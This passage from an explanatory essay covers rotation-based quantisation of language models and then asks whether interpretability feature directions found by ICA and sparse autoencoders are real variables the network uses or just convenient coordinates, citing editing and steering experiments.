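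*TurboQuant* (2025) first rotates each vector at random, so every coordinate is distributed like the projection of a fixed point onto a random direction, which is nearly Gaussian. *3DTurboQuant* (2026) explains that because this distribution is known, an engineer can choose the best rounding levels once, without looking at the data. *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (2026) points out that two earlier methods used the same distribution.

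*QuaRot* (2024) builds rotations into the weights of a language model without changing what the model computes before rounding. The table shows the perplexity of three Llama 2 models using 4-bit numbers. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. A randomised Hadamard matrix is a rotation whose entries all have the same absolute value, 1/√d.

| Model size | No quantisation | 4 bits, uniformly random rotation | 4 bits, randomised Hadamard matrix |
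|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 5.47 | 7.45 | 6.10 |
| 13 billion | 4.88 | 5.84 | 5.40 |
| 70 billion | 3.32 | 4.07 | 3.79 |

*DFRot* (2024) traces the difference between the two rotations to the rare tokens with massive activations. The difference disappeared when those tokens were represented with 16-bit numbers and all the others with 4-bit numbers.

A vector with nearly all of its length in one of 4,096 coordinates suggests why. A Hadamard matrix turns it into coordinates of nearly equal size, whose distribution has two equal spikes, one positive and one negative. These are easy to round. A uniformly random rotation gives it nearly Gaussian coordinates, which are harder to round because the largest is almost four times the typical size.

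Rotation makes structure harder to see in individual coordinates but doesn't remove it. *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) stresses that these methods apply one fixed rotation to all vectors, which can't make an uneven cloud of vectors the same in every direction. Vectors that lie in a low-dimensional subspace still lie in one after rotation, even though each coordinate can have the expected distribution. A rotated model also gives the same outputs as the original, apart from rounding, so the features it uses are still there, and ICA would find the same directions in rotated form.

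### From exceptional to used

Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a six-level scale. The lowest level is the claim that a feature is present in the activations, and the highest is an explanation of the network's computation. They point out that a network does not necessarily use a feature that people can describe well, and that claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. High kurtosis, clear labels and accurate classifiers support claims near the bottom.

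On a realist reading, the exceptional directions are variables that the network computes with. They exist whether or not anyone finds them, like the two pieces of music in the loudspeaker example, so the search for them has a right answer. Klindt and colleagues start from a related assumption about the world, that real hidden variables generate the data. They call this assumption somewhat controversial, "akin to positing the existence of an ideal Platonic reality", and consider it more widely accepted that features can be extracted from data. They argue that their theory works on either view.

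On an instrumentalist reading, a direction is a good coordinate if it helps people describe, predict or change the network's behaviour. Several sets of directions may do this equally well, and there need not be a fact about which is correct. The moderate overlap between ICA and SAE directions fits this reading, since both did well in the same tests. *Superposition Without Interference* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) goes further and argues that the strong overlaps between SAE features make it impossible to find a single canonical set.

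The strongest evidence for realism comes from comparing networks. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found that transformers trained independently on the same task differ mainly by a nearly random rotation of their internal coordinates. McCann fitted one rotation to a single batch of activations and used it to transfer SAE features and steering vectors (directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations) from one network to another without retraining. The directions are therefore not specific to one training run. They could still reflect the data rather than the computation, as in the random networks, but this makes the transfer of steering vectors harder to explain, because those vectors affect behaviour.

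Interventions bear on the choice only if the experiment measures their effect on the network's output. The SAEBench test that sets features to zero measures only the effect on classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues measured the model's output on sentences in which it has to name the person who receives something. They replaced selected features with their values from a sentence containing a different name, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the second sentence. Achieving a given change took fewer replacements with SAE features than with principal components. This shows that the model's output depends on the edited directions, but the experiment didn't include ICA or random directions.

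Miller and colleagues tested whether an edit can change one thing without affecting the rest. In a version of Gemma 2 2B, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" while the model solved a word problem about letters. The model wrote about "Aquaman" and still reached the correct answer of 624. They also proved a bound on the unwanted effects of such edits, and this bound shrinks as the features get closer to perpendicular.

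The result is impressive as a method of control, but it doesn't show that the original Gemma network used nearly perpendicular features. Miller and colleagues trained the SAE to have such features, inserted it into the model so that all information passed through it, and then adjusted the model to work with it. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn to use them.

An instrumentalist can accept all of these successes, because useful coordinates should allow useful edits. To support realism, an experiment would have to show that the chosen directions work better than nearby ones. For example, researchers could edit the activations with equal strength along two ICA components and along several directions between them, then count how many later features and output words each edit changes. If the network uses the two components as separate variables, edits along them should change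 the fewest features and words. If edits along the directions in between change just as few, the components are only one convenient choice among many. The test has to measure effects on the model's output because the components would score better on kurtosis in either case.
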